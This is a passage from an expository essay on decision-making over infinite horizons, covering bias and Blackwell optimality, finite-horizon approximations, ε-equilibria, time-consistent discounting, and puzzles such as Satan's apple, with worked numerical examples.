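In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) call the long-run average "often too asymptotic". A natural refinement is to break ties using bias, the total amount by which a plan's rewards exceed or fall short of its own average. (If the running total of these differences keeps oscillating, we average it over time.) The worker who starts immediately has a bias of 0, while the one who starts after 1,000 steps falls short by 1 at each of those steps and has a bias of −1,000.

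Average and bias together give a version of Bellman's equation without discounting. If the best average *g* is the same from every state, the equation is

*g* + *h*(*s*) = the maximum over actions *a* of *r*(*s*, *a*) + E[*h*(*s*′)],

where *h* measures how much better it is to start in one state than in another. For the carpenter, *g* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.5 higher for a sharp saw than for a dull one. Cutting with a dull saw gives 0.4 + *h*(dull), while sharpening gives 0 + *h*(sharp) = 0.5 + *h*(dull), so sharpening is better. Two comparisons are again enough to find the plan with the best average.

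If the best average depends on where the agent starts, the agent must first compare the averages it can still reach and use bias only to break ties. Wang and Atia extend this ordering to problems where the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities and plans for the worst case. They prove that any finite solution of their equations gives the best guaranteed average and a plan that achieves it. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) describes an approximate method for finding plans that also have the best bias.

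Under the overtaking criterion, a stream of rewards *x* is better than a stream *y* if, from some step onwards, the running total of *x* is always higher. Starting work immediately overtakes starting late, since its total stays ahead by 1,000. But the criterion cannot rank some pairs, such as taking 2 and entering the payment arrangement from earlier, whose running total of 3, 0, 3, 0, … never stays above or below 2. A variant called average-overtaking compares the averages of the running totals. It ranks taking 2 higher, because its average is 2 and the arrangement's is 1.5. In problems with finitely many states and actions, average-overtaking selects the same plans as bias.

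### Blackwell optimality

A plan is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, so the agent doesn't have to settle on a particular one. For the carpenter with a dull saw, sharpening and cutting in turn is worth γ/(1 − γ²), and always cutting is worth 0.4/(1 − γ). Taking turns is better when γ/(1 + γ) exceeds 0.4, that is, when γ is above 2/3. It remains the best plan for every γ between 2/3 and 1, so it is Blackwell optimal.

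In problems with finitely many states and actions, a stationary Blackwell-optimal plan always exists, and it also has the best long-run average reward. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, explain why the ranking of stationary plans must stop changing once γ passes some threshold below 1. There are finitely many such plans, and the value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of any two can cross only finitely often unless they are always equal.

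Blackwell optimality solves the problem of the late worker, since any delay lowers the discounted value at every discount factor. It can also break ties between options with the same average reward and bias. Suppose the agent may enter the payment arrangement now or one step later. Both options have an average reward of 0 and a bias of 1.5, but their discounted values are 3/(1 + γ) and 3γ/(1 + γ), so entering now is better at every discount factor below 1.

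| Comparison | Average | Overtaking | Bias | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work now, or after 1,000 steps | tie | now | now | now |
| take 2, or enter the arrangement | tie | no ranking | take 2 | take 2 |
| enter the arrangement now, or one step later | tie | no ranking | tie | now |

Boone and Tuynman describe a hierarchy of such tests, in which each level breaks ties left by the one before. A Blackwell-optimal plan passes all of them. Allamigeon and colleagues show that if the size of the rewards is fixed, the number of levels an agent has to check grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of states.

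Finding such a plan can still be hard. The obvious method is to solve the discounted problem with a discount factor above the threshold, but the threshold may be very close to 1. An agent that can give up a reward of 1 today for an extra 0.001 at every later step should do so only if γ is above about 0.999. Allamigeon and colleagues cite problems with *n* states in which 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold is on the order of 2^(*n*/3), or about a million for 60 states. The running time of standard methods grows with this quantity. As of October 2026, it was not known whether an algorithm can find Blackwell-optimal plans in polynomial time.

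Learning adds a further difficulty. In Boone and Tuynman's main example, one plan has a long-run average of 2 and another has 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. The first plan is better if θ is exactly 0, because its early reward is higher, but the second is better if θ is even slightly positive. No amount of noisy data can establish that θ is exactly 0. Boone and Tuynman give an algorithm whose probability of recommending the wrong plan tends to 0, but in this case the agent can never know that it has found the right one. They prove that an agent can stop learning with a chosen level of confidence only if exactly one plan satisfies the Bellman equations for average and bias.

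*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Blackwell optimality to favour short reasoning without sacrificing accuracy. Suppose one plan takes 10 steps and succeeds 80% of the time, while another takes 50 steps and succeeds 90% of the time. At a discount factor of 0.99, the shorter plan is worth 0.72 and the longer one 0.54. At 0.999, the shorter plan is worth 0.79 and the longer one 0.86, so the longer plan is better. A Blackwell-optimal plan has the highest chance of success and is the shortest of the plans with that chance. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) extends the idea to agents that care about risk as well as expected reward.

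### Flynn's counterexample

With infinitely many states, a Blackwell-optimal plan may not have the best average reward. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, constructed an example with countably many states, finitely many actions and bounded rewards.

Suppose an agent chooses once between a steady reward of 0.4 per step and a stream of ones and zeros in blocks that double in length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. The stream's average is 1/3 after 3 steps, after 15 steps (5/15) and after 63 steps (21/63). In between, it rises to about 2/3, and it never settles. An agent that goes by the lowest long-run average should take the steady 0.4.

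Discounting smooths out these swings because it reduces the weight of rewards gradually instead of cutting them off at a particular step. The stream's discounted value per step, which is its total discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ, stays close to 0.5 as γ approaches 1. The steady option gives 0.4 on the same scale. Choosing the stream is therefore Blackwell optimal, even though its lowest long-run average is 1/3.

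This can't happen with a stationary plan in a finite problem. The agent would have to keep track of an unlimited number of steps to produce ever longer blocks, and finitely many states can't record them. Flynn also gave conditions that rule out the conflict in larger problems.

### Infinite totals as numbers

Averaging and overtaking both avoid giving a number to an infinite total. The philosopher Toby Ord assigns one in *Evaluating the Infinite* (Forethought, 2025), using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite and infinitesimally small ones. He represents each sum by its sequence of running totals. The stream 1, 1, 1, … has running totals 1, 2, 3, …, which represent an infinite number called ω. The stream 0, 1, 1, … adds up to ω − 1, and the worker who starts after 1,000 idle steps gets ω − 1,000, which is still infinite but smaller than ω by the reward lost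 to the delay.

Two sequences represent the same hyperreal number if they agree on a "large" set of steps. Any set that leaves out only finitely many steps is large. Whether some other sets are large, such as the set of odd-numbered steps, depends on the choice of ultrafilter, which is the collection of sets that count as large. The payment arrangement's running totals are 3 at odd steps and 0 at even ones, so its value is 3 if the set of odd steps is large and 0 if the set of even steps is. Taking 2 is therefore better only under ultrafilters that include the set of even steps.

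If we accept only the rankings that hold under every ultrafilter, we get exactly the overtaking criterion, with the same gaps. Choosing one ultrafilter would fill the gaps, but nobody can specify one completely. Ord cites results showing that this problem is hard to avoid if improving any single reward must make a stream better and reordering finitely many rewards must make no difference. Any such ranking either leaves some pairs of streams unranked or depends on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without showing how to construct them.

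Even if every plan can be valued, there may be no best plan. Suppose an agent can spend any number of steps training, and each step of training raises its later wage by 1 per step. If it trains for *n* steps and then works forever, it receives *n*(ω − *n*). One more step would add ω − 2*n* − 1, which is infinite for every finite *n*. The agent should therefore always train a little longer, but if it trains forever, it receives nothing. Ord doesn't offer the method as a solution to such paradoxes, which arise from having infinitely many choices.

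## Can a long finite horizon stand in for an endless one?

A common way to use backward induction on an endless problem is to cut the problem off after *N* steps and solve the shorter version as an approximation. With bounded rewards and discounting, the answer is nearly right if *N* is large enough. Without discounting, the answer can stay wrong however large *N* is, and an agent that keeps moving the cut-off later as it goes can put off a reward forever.

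### Cutting off a discounted problem

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, and the endless problem has optimal value *V*. After the first *N* steps, no plan can earn more than γ^*N*/(1 − γ), by the same kind of sum that bounded *w*(*t*). A plan worth *V* must therefore earn at least *V* − γ^*N*/(1 − γ) in the first *N* steps. The best *N*-step plan earns at least as much over those steps, and later rewards can't reduce its total because none is negative. So an agent that follows this plan falls short of *V* by at most γ^*N*/(1 − γ), whatever it does after step *N*.

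The largest total possible in a problem of this kind is 1/(1 − γ), and an agent that plans *N* steps ahead falls short by at most a fraction γ^*N* of that. To keep the shortfall below 1% of the largest total, the agent needs to plan 44 steps ahead if γ is 0.9, 459 steps if γ is 0.99, and 4,603 steps if γ is 0.999.

This is a worst case, and many problems need a far shorter horizon. If the carpenter's work stops after *N* steps, the best plan is to sharpen a dull saw at every step except the last, when there is no time left to use the sharpened saw. A carpenter who looked only one step ahead would never sharpen the saw, but looking two steps ahead is enough to get the first action right, since sharpening and then cutting is worth 0.99 and cutting twice with a dull saw is worth 0.796.

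### Approximate equilibria of long games

With several players, a cut-off can change the result. Suppose two players choose in every round whether to cooperate. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. If the players know which round is the last, both will defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and by the same reasoning they defect in every round back to the first. If the game never ends and the players are patient enough, they can also cooperate forever, because each expects a defection to end the cooperation.

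The long game looks more like the endless one if we also accept approximate equilibria. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, simplify an example by the economist Roy Radner. Each player cooperates until someone defects, and defects from then on. The only profitable change is to defect in the last round, which gains 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 460 rounds, that gain is worth just under 0.01 at the start. The two plans therefore form an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01, meaning that neither player can gain more than 0.01 by switching plans.

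Fudenberg and Levine proved a general result for games that are continuous at infinity, where the amount still at stake after *m* steps, *w*(*m*), tends to 0. In these games, the subgame-perfect equilibria of the endless game are the limits of ε-equilibria of finite games, as the finite games get longer and ε shrinks to 0. We can see why by going in each direction:

- **From finite to endless.** Suppose that no player can gain more than ε in the game cut off at step *m*. In the endless game, a player can also change what happens after step *m*, but this is worth at most *w*(*m*). So no player can gain more than ε + *w*(*m*), which *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) states as a lemma. If the limit of such plans still left some player a gain of *g*, then plans late in the sequence would leave a gain of at least *g*/2, which is impossible once ε + *w*(*m*) is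 smaller than that.
- **From endless to finite.** Take an exact equilibrium of the endless game and cut it off at step *m*. The cut changes the payoff of the equilibrium by at most *w*(*m*), and it changes the payoff of any alternative by at most *w*(*m*) too. So no player can gain more than 2*w*(*m*) in the shorter game.

The result also helps explain why some games change greatly when they become endless and others don't. In Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and there is only one subgame-perfect equilibrium whether or not the game has a last round. The ε-equilibria of the finite bargaining games converge to a single outcome as ε shrinks and the horizon grows. In the prisoner's dilemma, many different ε-equilibria remain, and in the limit they become exact equilibria of the endless game. *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (Fudenberg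 and Levine, 1986) extends the approach to other ways of simplifying a game and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a game's equilibria to be limits of ε-equilibria of games with fewer strategies.

This argument depends on valuing gains from the start of the game. A player who reaches round 460 can gain a full 1 by defecting, which is not small when valued in that round. Mailath and colleagues show that if players value each gain at the time they could make it, the only ε-equilibrium of the finite game for any ε below 1 is to defect throughout. A long finite game is therefore a good model of the endless one for someone choosing a plan at the start, but less so for someone who reconsiders near the end.

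Continuity at infinity is also essential. In another of their examples, two players can each take a surplus or pass, and the surplus grows just fast enough to offset discounting. A player who takes it alone in any round gets a payoff worth 1/2 at the start of the game, and the other gets nothing. If both take it in round *t*, each gets (1 − δ^*t*)/2, where δ is the discount factor. Suppose both plan to pass until round *t* and then take. A player would gain only δ^*t*/2 by taking one round earlier, so for large *t* this is an ε-equilibrium with a tiny ε. But as *t* grows, these plans approach "always pass", which gives both players 0. That limit is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 1/2 by taking the surplus in any round, however late.

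### When every finite horizon gives the wrong value

Without discounting, a cut-off can leave out a loss that the agent can't avoid. Suppose an agent picks any whole number *n* and then loses 1 after *n* steps. If we count only the first *N* steps, the agent can pick a number larger than *N* and lose nothing, so the best *N*-step total is 0 for every *N*. But in the endless problem the agent always loses 1 eventually, so the best total is −1. This example is part of a more elaborate one that *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming* (Maitra and Sudderth, 1990) uses to study which plans an agent should be able to choose from.

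We can see where the calculation goes wrong by working backward one step at a time. At stage 0, every node has a value of 0. At each later stage, we apply Bellman's equation to the values from the stage before.

| Stage | Payment due in 1 step | In 2 steps | In 3 steps | Before picking a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
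| limit of all finite stages | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| one stage after the limit | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At every finite stage, only finitely many numbers have a value of −1, so the agent still seems able to avoid a loss by choosing one of the others. In the limit, every number has a value of −1, but the first node still has the value 0 that it had at each finite stage, so the limit doesn't satisfy Bellman's equation. Applying the equation once more gives the first node its correct value of −1.

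This remedy works for every problem in negative dynamic programming, where no reward is positive. The values start at 0, the most optimistic estimate. Each stage lowers them or leaves them unchanged, but never takes them below the optimal values. If the limit of the finite stages is still too high, we continue iterating from that limit, through further limits if necessary. The process must eventually stop, and it can stop only at a solution of Bellman's equation. This solution is at least as high as the optimal value, which is the highest nonpositive solution, so the two are equal.

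One extra stage isn't always enough. If the agent has to pick a second number when the first countdown ends, and gets the reward only after the second countdown, the calculation needs two limits. Maitra and Sudderth show that even with countably many states and actions, no single number of stages, finite or countably infinite, is enough for all problems. They also describe a problem of Blackwell's, with uncountably many states, in which no countable number of stages is enough. The method shows that Bellman's equation and the starting point of 0 determine the right value, but nobody could run it as a computer program in the harder cases.

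The difficulty doesn't arise in two kinds of problem. If no reward is negative, the *N*-step values rise to the optimal value, because a plan's total is the limit of its running total, which later steps can't reduce. In the waiting problem, for example, the best *N*-step total is 1 − 1/*N*, which tends to 1. If rewards are never positive but the agent has only finitely many actions at each node, it can't keep choosing a larger number, and the *N*-step values again approach the optimal value. *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming* (2015) gives a more general condition, under which the relevant sets of actions may be infinite but must be compact.

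Even when the values are right, the limit of the best plans can be wrong. In the waiting problem, the best *N*-step plan is to stop at step *N*, but the limit of these plans is to wait forever. An agent that fixes *N* at the start will still do well if it stops at step *N*, but it may wait forever if it keeps postponing *N*.

### A cut-off that moves

Many agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead and make a new plan at every step. Suppose an agent owns a prize that is worth *n* if cashed in on day *n*, and the agent always considers five days, including today. On day 1 it plans to cash in on day 5. On day 2 it plans to cash in on day 6, and on day 5 it plans to wait until day 9. The agent therefore never cashes in and receives 0, the worst possible result.

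A fixed end date causes no such delay. On day 1, an agent that counts only rewards up to day 5 plans to collect its reward on day 5. On day 2 it still has the same plan, and it ends up receiving 5. An agent that counts rewards up to day 100 receives 100. No end date is best here, because a later one always gives a larger reward, but any fixed end date is better than a window that keeps moving.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses what is in effect the waiting problem without its first step, so cashing in yields 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. An agent that gives equal weight to the current step and the next, and looks no further, always prefers to wait one more step. Lattimore and Hutter compare it with an agent that discounts by γ per step and looks ahead without limit. With γ = 0.9, for example, cashing in at the first four steps is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075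 and 0.5832, so this agent cashes in at the third.

The short window only partly explains the first agent's behavior. If the agent kept its two-step window and discounted by 0.9, it too would cash in at the third step, because 3/4 now is worth more than 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72 from the next step. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts them within its window, a moving window of *H* steps has the same guarantee as a fixed cut-off after *H* steps.

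Each day, the agent can keep the rest of yesterday's plan and add any action for the new last day. The added reward can't be negative, so what the agent has already collected plus what it expects from its current window never falls below what it expected on the first day, which is the best *H*-step total. After *t* steps, the expected part is worth at most γ^*t*/(1 − γ), which tends to 0. Over the endless horizon, the agent therefore collects at least the best *H*-step total, which is within γ^*H*/(1 − γ) of the optimal value.

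With the growing prize, the first half of this argument still holds, since the agent expects 5 on day 1, 6 on day 2 and 7 on day 3. But the expected part need not shrink, so the agent can keep expecting more and more without collecting any of it.

Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth and rarely suffer serious delays of this kind, presumably because most strategic games don't reward such waiting. Designers who want a guarantee can instead give the agent a fixed lifetime. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) does this for agents that must predict their own future actions. However, someone has to know the lifetime in advance.

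### Which discount rules prevent changes of plan?

A moving window is an extreme case of discounting by delay. It gives the next few steps a weight of 1 and everything later a weight of 0. Less extreme rules can also make an agent change its plans. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this pattern. It gives a reward *d* days away a weight of 1/(1 + κ*d*), where κ sets how impatient the agent is. With κ = 1, the values are as follows.

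| Days until the $100 | Value of $100 | Value of $110 one day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 10.00 | tie |
| 8 | 11.11 | 11.00 | $100 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 55.00 | $100 |

The agent plans to wait for the larger payment but changes its mind when the smaller one is eight days away, even though only time has passed.

With geometric discounting, a reward *d* days away has weight γ^*d*, so an agent compares 100 with 110γ on every day and its choice can't change. Strotz showed that no other rule based only on delay has this property. Rewards that are *n* and *n* + 1 days away today will be *n* − 1 and *n* days away tomorrow. Every choice between them stays the same only if the ratio of their weights does. So the rule must be geometric, with each weight the same multiple of the one before.

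Geometric discounting can also represent a finite horizon of unknown length. An agent that faces a 1% risk of dying after each step, and cares about nothing that happens after its death, ranks plans exactly as an immortal agent with γ = 0.99 does. Its life will almost certainly be finite, but because the risk never changes, the probability distribution of its remaining lifespan is the same after every step it survives.

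Lattimore and Hutter generalise Strotz's result to weights that may also depend on the agent's age. Let *d*(*k*, *t*) be the weight that the agent gives on day *k* to a reward on day *t*. The agent never changes its plans, whatever problem it faces, if and only if for every *k* there is a positive number α such that

*d*(*k*, *t*) = α × *d*(1, *t*) for all *t* ≥ *k*.

The agent may change its remaining weights only by scaling them all up or down by the same factor. If the ratio between two dates' weights changed, we could choose a reward for each date so that the agent preferred the first reward under its old weights and the second under its new ones.

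A fixed end date meets this condition, because each date keeps its weight of 1 or 0. The moving five-day window doesn't, because the weight of day 6 changes from 0 on day 1 to 1 on day 2. The condition also allows rules that are far from geometric. Suppose an agent always gives day *t* a weight of 1/*t*². On day 1, a reward tomorrow counts for a quarter as much as one today, but by day 100 it counts for 98% as much. The agent becomes more patient as it ages, but it never reverses a choice between two dates, because each date's weight stays the same.

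Small departures from the condition do only limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss from changing plans, judged by the agent's original weights, can't be much more than the total amount its weights change over time. Rounding errors in geometric weights are therefore harmless, and so is cutting the weights off at a large enough depth. But the changes can add up. In one of their constructions, the weights change by the same small amount δ each day, and after *t* days the agent has lost nearly *t* × δ.

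An agent that knows its weights will change can plan as a sophisticated chooser does. Strotz called this "consistent planning", according to *Optimal Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time* (2017). For the growing prize and the five-day window, one such plan is to cash in on day 5, day 10, day 15 and so on, if the prize is still there. On day 5, the agent knows that if it waits, it won't cash in until day 10, which lies outside its window, so it cashes in at once. But cashing in on days 1, 6, 11 and so on is equally stable and yields only 1. Lattimore and Hutter find the same ambiguity in their example, where one stable plan yields 1/2 and the other 2/3, and they see it as a reason to choose consistent weights in the first place.

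### Estimating what lies beyond the cut-off

So far, the agent has ignored whatever comes after the cut-off, but it could estimate its value instead. Hammond develops this idea for decisions too large to model in full. Wherever the agent cuts off part of the tree, it gives that node a number estimating what the missing part would be worth if the agent could analyse it completely. It then works backwards from these estimates as though they were final payoffs.

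Chess programs work roughly this way. A program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it analyses some moves in detail and assigns a value to each position where the analysis stops. It can estimate these values by simulating possible continuations. Hammond also wants to allow for "enlivened" trees, which grow in ways the agent could not have modelled. His main literary example is Odysseus, whose decision about the Sirens changes as Circe tells him more about what lies ahead. The central result is that the earlier argument for maximising expected utility can be adapted to these trees, with the agent's estimates replacing the missing consequences.

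With discounting, even rough estimates of the value remaining at the cut-off can lead to good choices. If every estimate is within *e* of the true value and the cut-off is *N* steps away, the errors change the calculated value at the start by at most γ^*N* × *e*. When γ is 0.99, an error of 10 at a cut-off 459 steps away changes that value by less than 0.1.

Without discounting, an error in the value assigned at the cut-off doesn't shrink as the horizon gets longer. In the penalty version of the all-or-nothing problem, where going left for the first time costs 1, suppose the agent assigns −1 to the cut-off node that it reaches by going right throughout. Going left now and going right until the cut-off then both seem to cost 1, so the agent sees no reason to go right. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because the longer path ends in the same −1. As *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal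 Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming* explains for costs, a calculation that starts from the wrong solution of Bellman's equation won't reach the right one.

Perfect estimates don't solve the problem either. If an agent in the waiting problem puts the correct value of 1 at each cut-off node and builds a new tree at every step, it follows the conserving plan "always wait" and gets 0. Hammond's result covers how to choose consistently within a finite tree, given the agent's estimates, but it doesn't guarantee that a series of such choices will ever yield the estimated value.

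### Horizons too long to tell from endless ones

*Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon* (Sakahara and Sato, 2025) treats some finite numbers as if they were infinite. It uses an alternative to standard set theory that includes "huge" natural numbers, larger than any number one could reach by counting. It also treats quantities that people can't tell apart as equivalent. For example, most people couldn't tell a heap of a billion one-dollar bills from a heap with one more. A game with a huge number of rounds has a last round, but players at the start see it much as they would see an endless game.

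The paper models two views of such a long stretch of time. In the "perspective view", a player can tell apart individual rounds near the present and near the end, but everything between merges into a single distant future. In the "bird's eye view", the player sees only what fraction of the whole stretch has passed, so rounds 10 and 11 look like the same moment.

Backward induction relies on a long chain of comparisons. Suppose a game has a huge number of rounds τ, and each round adds 1/τ to a player's payoff. No single round makes a noticeable difference, but together they raise the payoff from 0 to 1. A player could therefore be indifferent between each payoff and the next, yet still prefer 1 to 0. Sakahara and Sato call the assumption that rules this out "huge transitivity" and show that backward induction is not guaranteed to work without it.

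Two of their examples involve only one agent. In one, an investor pays a small cost in every period, and the return exceeds the total cost only after a very long time. In the other, someone enjoys unhealthy food every day and falls ill in the distant future. Each investment is a waste on its own and each unhealthy meal is an improvement, but the whole series of investments is worthwhile and the whole series of meals leaves the person worse off. The all-or-nothing problem has a similar conflict, but in these examples the number of steps is formally finite.

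The approach also permits more cooperation in games. In Sakahara and Sato's version of the centipede game, two players take turns to continue or quit, and each completed round adds 2 to both payoffs. Quitting first is slightly better than letting the other player quit, so with five rounds the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is to quit at once. Sakahara and Sato find that with a huge number of rounds and no discounting, there is another equilibrium in which the players keep going, because both expect a total so large that the small gain from quitting first makes no noticeable difference.

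An ε-equilibrium supports cooperation for much the same reason, since players ignore a small gain. But ε fixes exactly how much they ignore, while players in the huge game ignore any finite amount once their total is huge. They wouldn't count giving up the payoffs from the first thousand rounds as a loss, a weakness the long-run average shares. Quitting at once also remains an equilibrium of the huge game, so the theory explains how cooperation could be reasonable without predicting that it will happen.

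## Can choices that are each dominant add up to a bad plan?

One unhealthy meal can do harm too small to notice. In the puzzle of Satan's apple, eating one more piece does no harm at all, whatever else the eater does, but eating every piece is a disaster.

### Satan's apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) describe a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take whichever she likes. She will be expelled from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces, but not if she takes finitely many. Either way, she eats what she has taken. Eve cares most about staying in the Garden and, after that, about eating as much apple as possible.

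Suppose piece *n* is worth 1/2ⁿ, so the whole apple is worth 1, and losing the Garden is worth −10.

| Pieces taken | Apple | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| piece 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| the first three | 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 |
| the first twenty | 0.999999 | 0 | 0.999999 |
| every even-numbered piece | 0.333 | −10 | −9.667 |
| all | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Satan advises Eve to decide one piece at a time, starting with piece 1. If she is going to take only finitely many of the others, taking piece 1 gives her more apple and no penalty. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will lose the Garden anyway, and piece 1 still gives her more apple. Either way, taking it adds 1/2 to her total. By the same reasoning, taking piece *n* adds 1/2ⁿ whatever she does about the rest, so taking dominates refusing for every piece. Eve agrees each time, takes every piece and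 ends up with −9.

She could have had a total of 0 by taking nothing. A complete selection fixes her total, so one selection dominates another whenever its total is higher. Taking none therefore dominates taking every piece, even though each choice to take a piece is dominant. Taking every piece also passes the earlier one-step check, because refusing a single piece would lose her a little apple and leave the penalty in place.

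### Why the inference works for an outfit

Satan's argument is plausible because similar arguments are sound in finite cases. Arntzenius and colleagues give the example of dressing for a party. You have finitely many shoes, socks, pants and so on, and one pair of green pants goes better than any other pair with every combination of the remaining clothes. It follows that you should wear the green pants:

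1. There are finitely many outfits, so at least one of them is best.
2. If a best outfit had other pants, swapping them for the green ones would improve it, which is impossible.
3. Every best outfit therefore includes the green pants.

The proof needs finiteness only in the first step. The swap also works for Eve, since adding piece 1 improves any selection without it. But without the first step, we can conclude only that *if* a selection is best, it includes piece 1. The same is true of every other piece, but this gives Eve no reason to take them all, because she has no best selection. Any finite selection improves with one more piece, and any infinite one is worse than taking nothing, so she can't reach the optimal value of 1.

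Infinitely many pieces alone don't cause the trouble. Without the penalty, taking the whole apple would be worth 1, more than any other selection, and Satan's advice would be correct.

Satan also couldn't set the trap with a finite apple. With 1,000 pieces and a penalty for taking more than 900, one more piece leaves Eve 10 worse off if she is going to take exactly 900 others, so taking it is no longer dominant. Any such limit creates a case in which a single piece triggers the penalty. This can't happen under Satan's actual rule, because adding one piece never turns a finite selection into an infinite one. Each piece is worth the same to Eve with the penalty as without it, so she can't work out which situation she is in by comparing options one piece at a time.

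The same thing can happen when a different person makes each choice, even if everyone wants the same result. Voorneveld, in *The Possibility of Impossible Stairways and Greener Grass*, shows that there are games in which the worst outcome occurs if everyone chooses the dominant action and the best occurs if everyone chooses the dominated one. Here is a simple game of this kind. Players 1, 2, 3 and so on each choose *A* or *B*, and all receive the same payoff:

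- 1 if only finitely many choose *B*;
- 0 if only finitely many choose *A*;
- otherwise, the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every player *n* who chooses *B*, which is always between 0 and 1.

Switching from *A* to *B* never lowers a player's payoff, and raises it in the third case, so *B* dominates *A*. Yet everyone gets 0 if all choose *B* and 1 if all choose *A*. Voorneveld's later paper, *The possibility of impossible stairways*, adds that a switch by any one player can always have the same effect in two games, even though the games have no best equilibrium in common.

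### What Eve should choose

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that "in infinite cases, rationality does not require one to choose one's dominant options." If it did, Eve would have to take every piece, and rationality can't require that when she could do better by taking none. This conclusion applies when Eve makes her whole selection at once. If the pieces come one by one, what she should do depends on whether she can bind herself, which a later section discusses.

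Arntzenius and colleagues regard restricting decision theory to finitely many options as a last resort for avoiding the puzzle, since the restriction looks arbitrary and wouldn't explain what the infinite puzzles have in common. They would instead give up a principle about packages of deals. According to this principle, someone who finds each deal in a package favourable, whatever other deals they accept, is committed to finding the whole package favourable. Eve finds each piece favourable in this sense but not the whole apple, and she isn't contradicting herself. A similar principle for bets also fails when there are infinitely many, as the next section explains.

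This still doesn't settle how much of the apple Eve should take. A rule against dominated selections doesn't help, because every selection is dominated. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) considers a weaker rule, which forbids a dominated option only if some available option is undominated. A referee thought the statistician Bruno de Finetti might have had this rule in mind. In Eve's case, the weaker rule forbids nothing, not even taking the whole apple.

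Arntzenius and colleagues settle for ranking the options. Taking two pieces is better than taking one, and taking three is better still. If the possible gains have an upper limit, Eve can also follow the vague advice to take a very large finite number. With the values above, twenty pieces bring her within a millionth of the limit. The advice is less useful if there is no limit. Suppose God lets a person choose any finite lifespan, and each extra year is worth as much as the last. Every choice then falls infinitely far short of what was possible, and no number of years counts as large enough unless we set an arbitrary threshold. The ranking still applies, since asking for two years is better than asking for one.

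### Wine, Hell and burnt roubles

In several older puzzles, a series of attractive steps also leads an agent to ruin, but in some of them the agent makes a mistake that Eve avoids.

The philosopher John Pollock described the simplest case in 1983, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. A bottle of EverBetter wine improves forever, and we have to decide when to drink it. This is the waiting problem again, and someone who always waits for a better wine never drinks any.

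In "Trumped", a man named Donald arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him a deal. If he spends one day in Hell, he will get two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory forever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. As he leaves Hell the next evening, God offers another two days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. Donald accepts this offer and every later one. If we count a day in Heaven as 1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0, accepting *k* deals and then stopping is worth 2*k* − *k* = *k*. But Donald never stops, so he spends eternity in Hell and never collects the days in Heaven he has earned.

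The third puzzle is "Rouble trouble". Donald pays a million dollars for the right to receive infinitely many offers of free money. At 12:00, a bank offers him ten roubles with serial numbers 1 to 10, provided he burns number 1. At 12:30, it offers him the next ten, provided he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he then holds. The next offer comes at 12:45, and the rest follow at ever shorter intervals before 1:00. If Donald accepts them all, he has 9 roubles after the first offer, 18 after the second and 9*n* after the *n*th. At 1:00 he has none, because he burned each rouble *n* at the *n*th offer.

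An earlier version, in Barrett and Arntzenius's *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, leaves the profit-maximiser even worse off. At each offer, the agent can take one dollar bill, or take a larger number and give back the lowest-numbered bill it holds, which is then destroyed. At the first offer, the second option gives the agent four bills and takes back one, for a profit of $3 instead of $1. An agent that takes the larger profit every time ends up with nothing, while one that takes a single bill every time keeps them all.

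The final amount drops to zero because the story determines what happens to each rouble, and none is left at the end. That amount is not the limit of the running totals. Machina and another critic, Pulier, tried to dissolve the puzzle in 2000. *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002) replies that they misunderstood both the puzzle and tasks with infinitely many steps in general.

Arntzenius and colleagues think Donald goes wrong in both stories by judging each offer without asking which later offers he will accept. We can see how much this mistake matters by comparing what one more acceptance does for an agent that later stops and for one that never stops. (For Trumped, the table assumes that a refusal ends the offers, which the original story leaves open.)

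| Puzzle | Accepting now, if the agent later stops | Accepting now, if the agent never stops |
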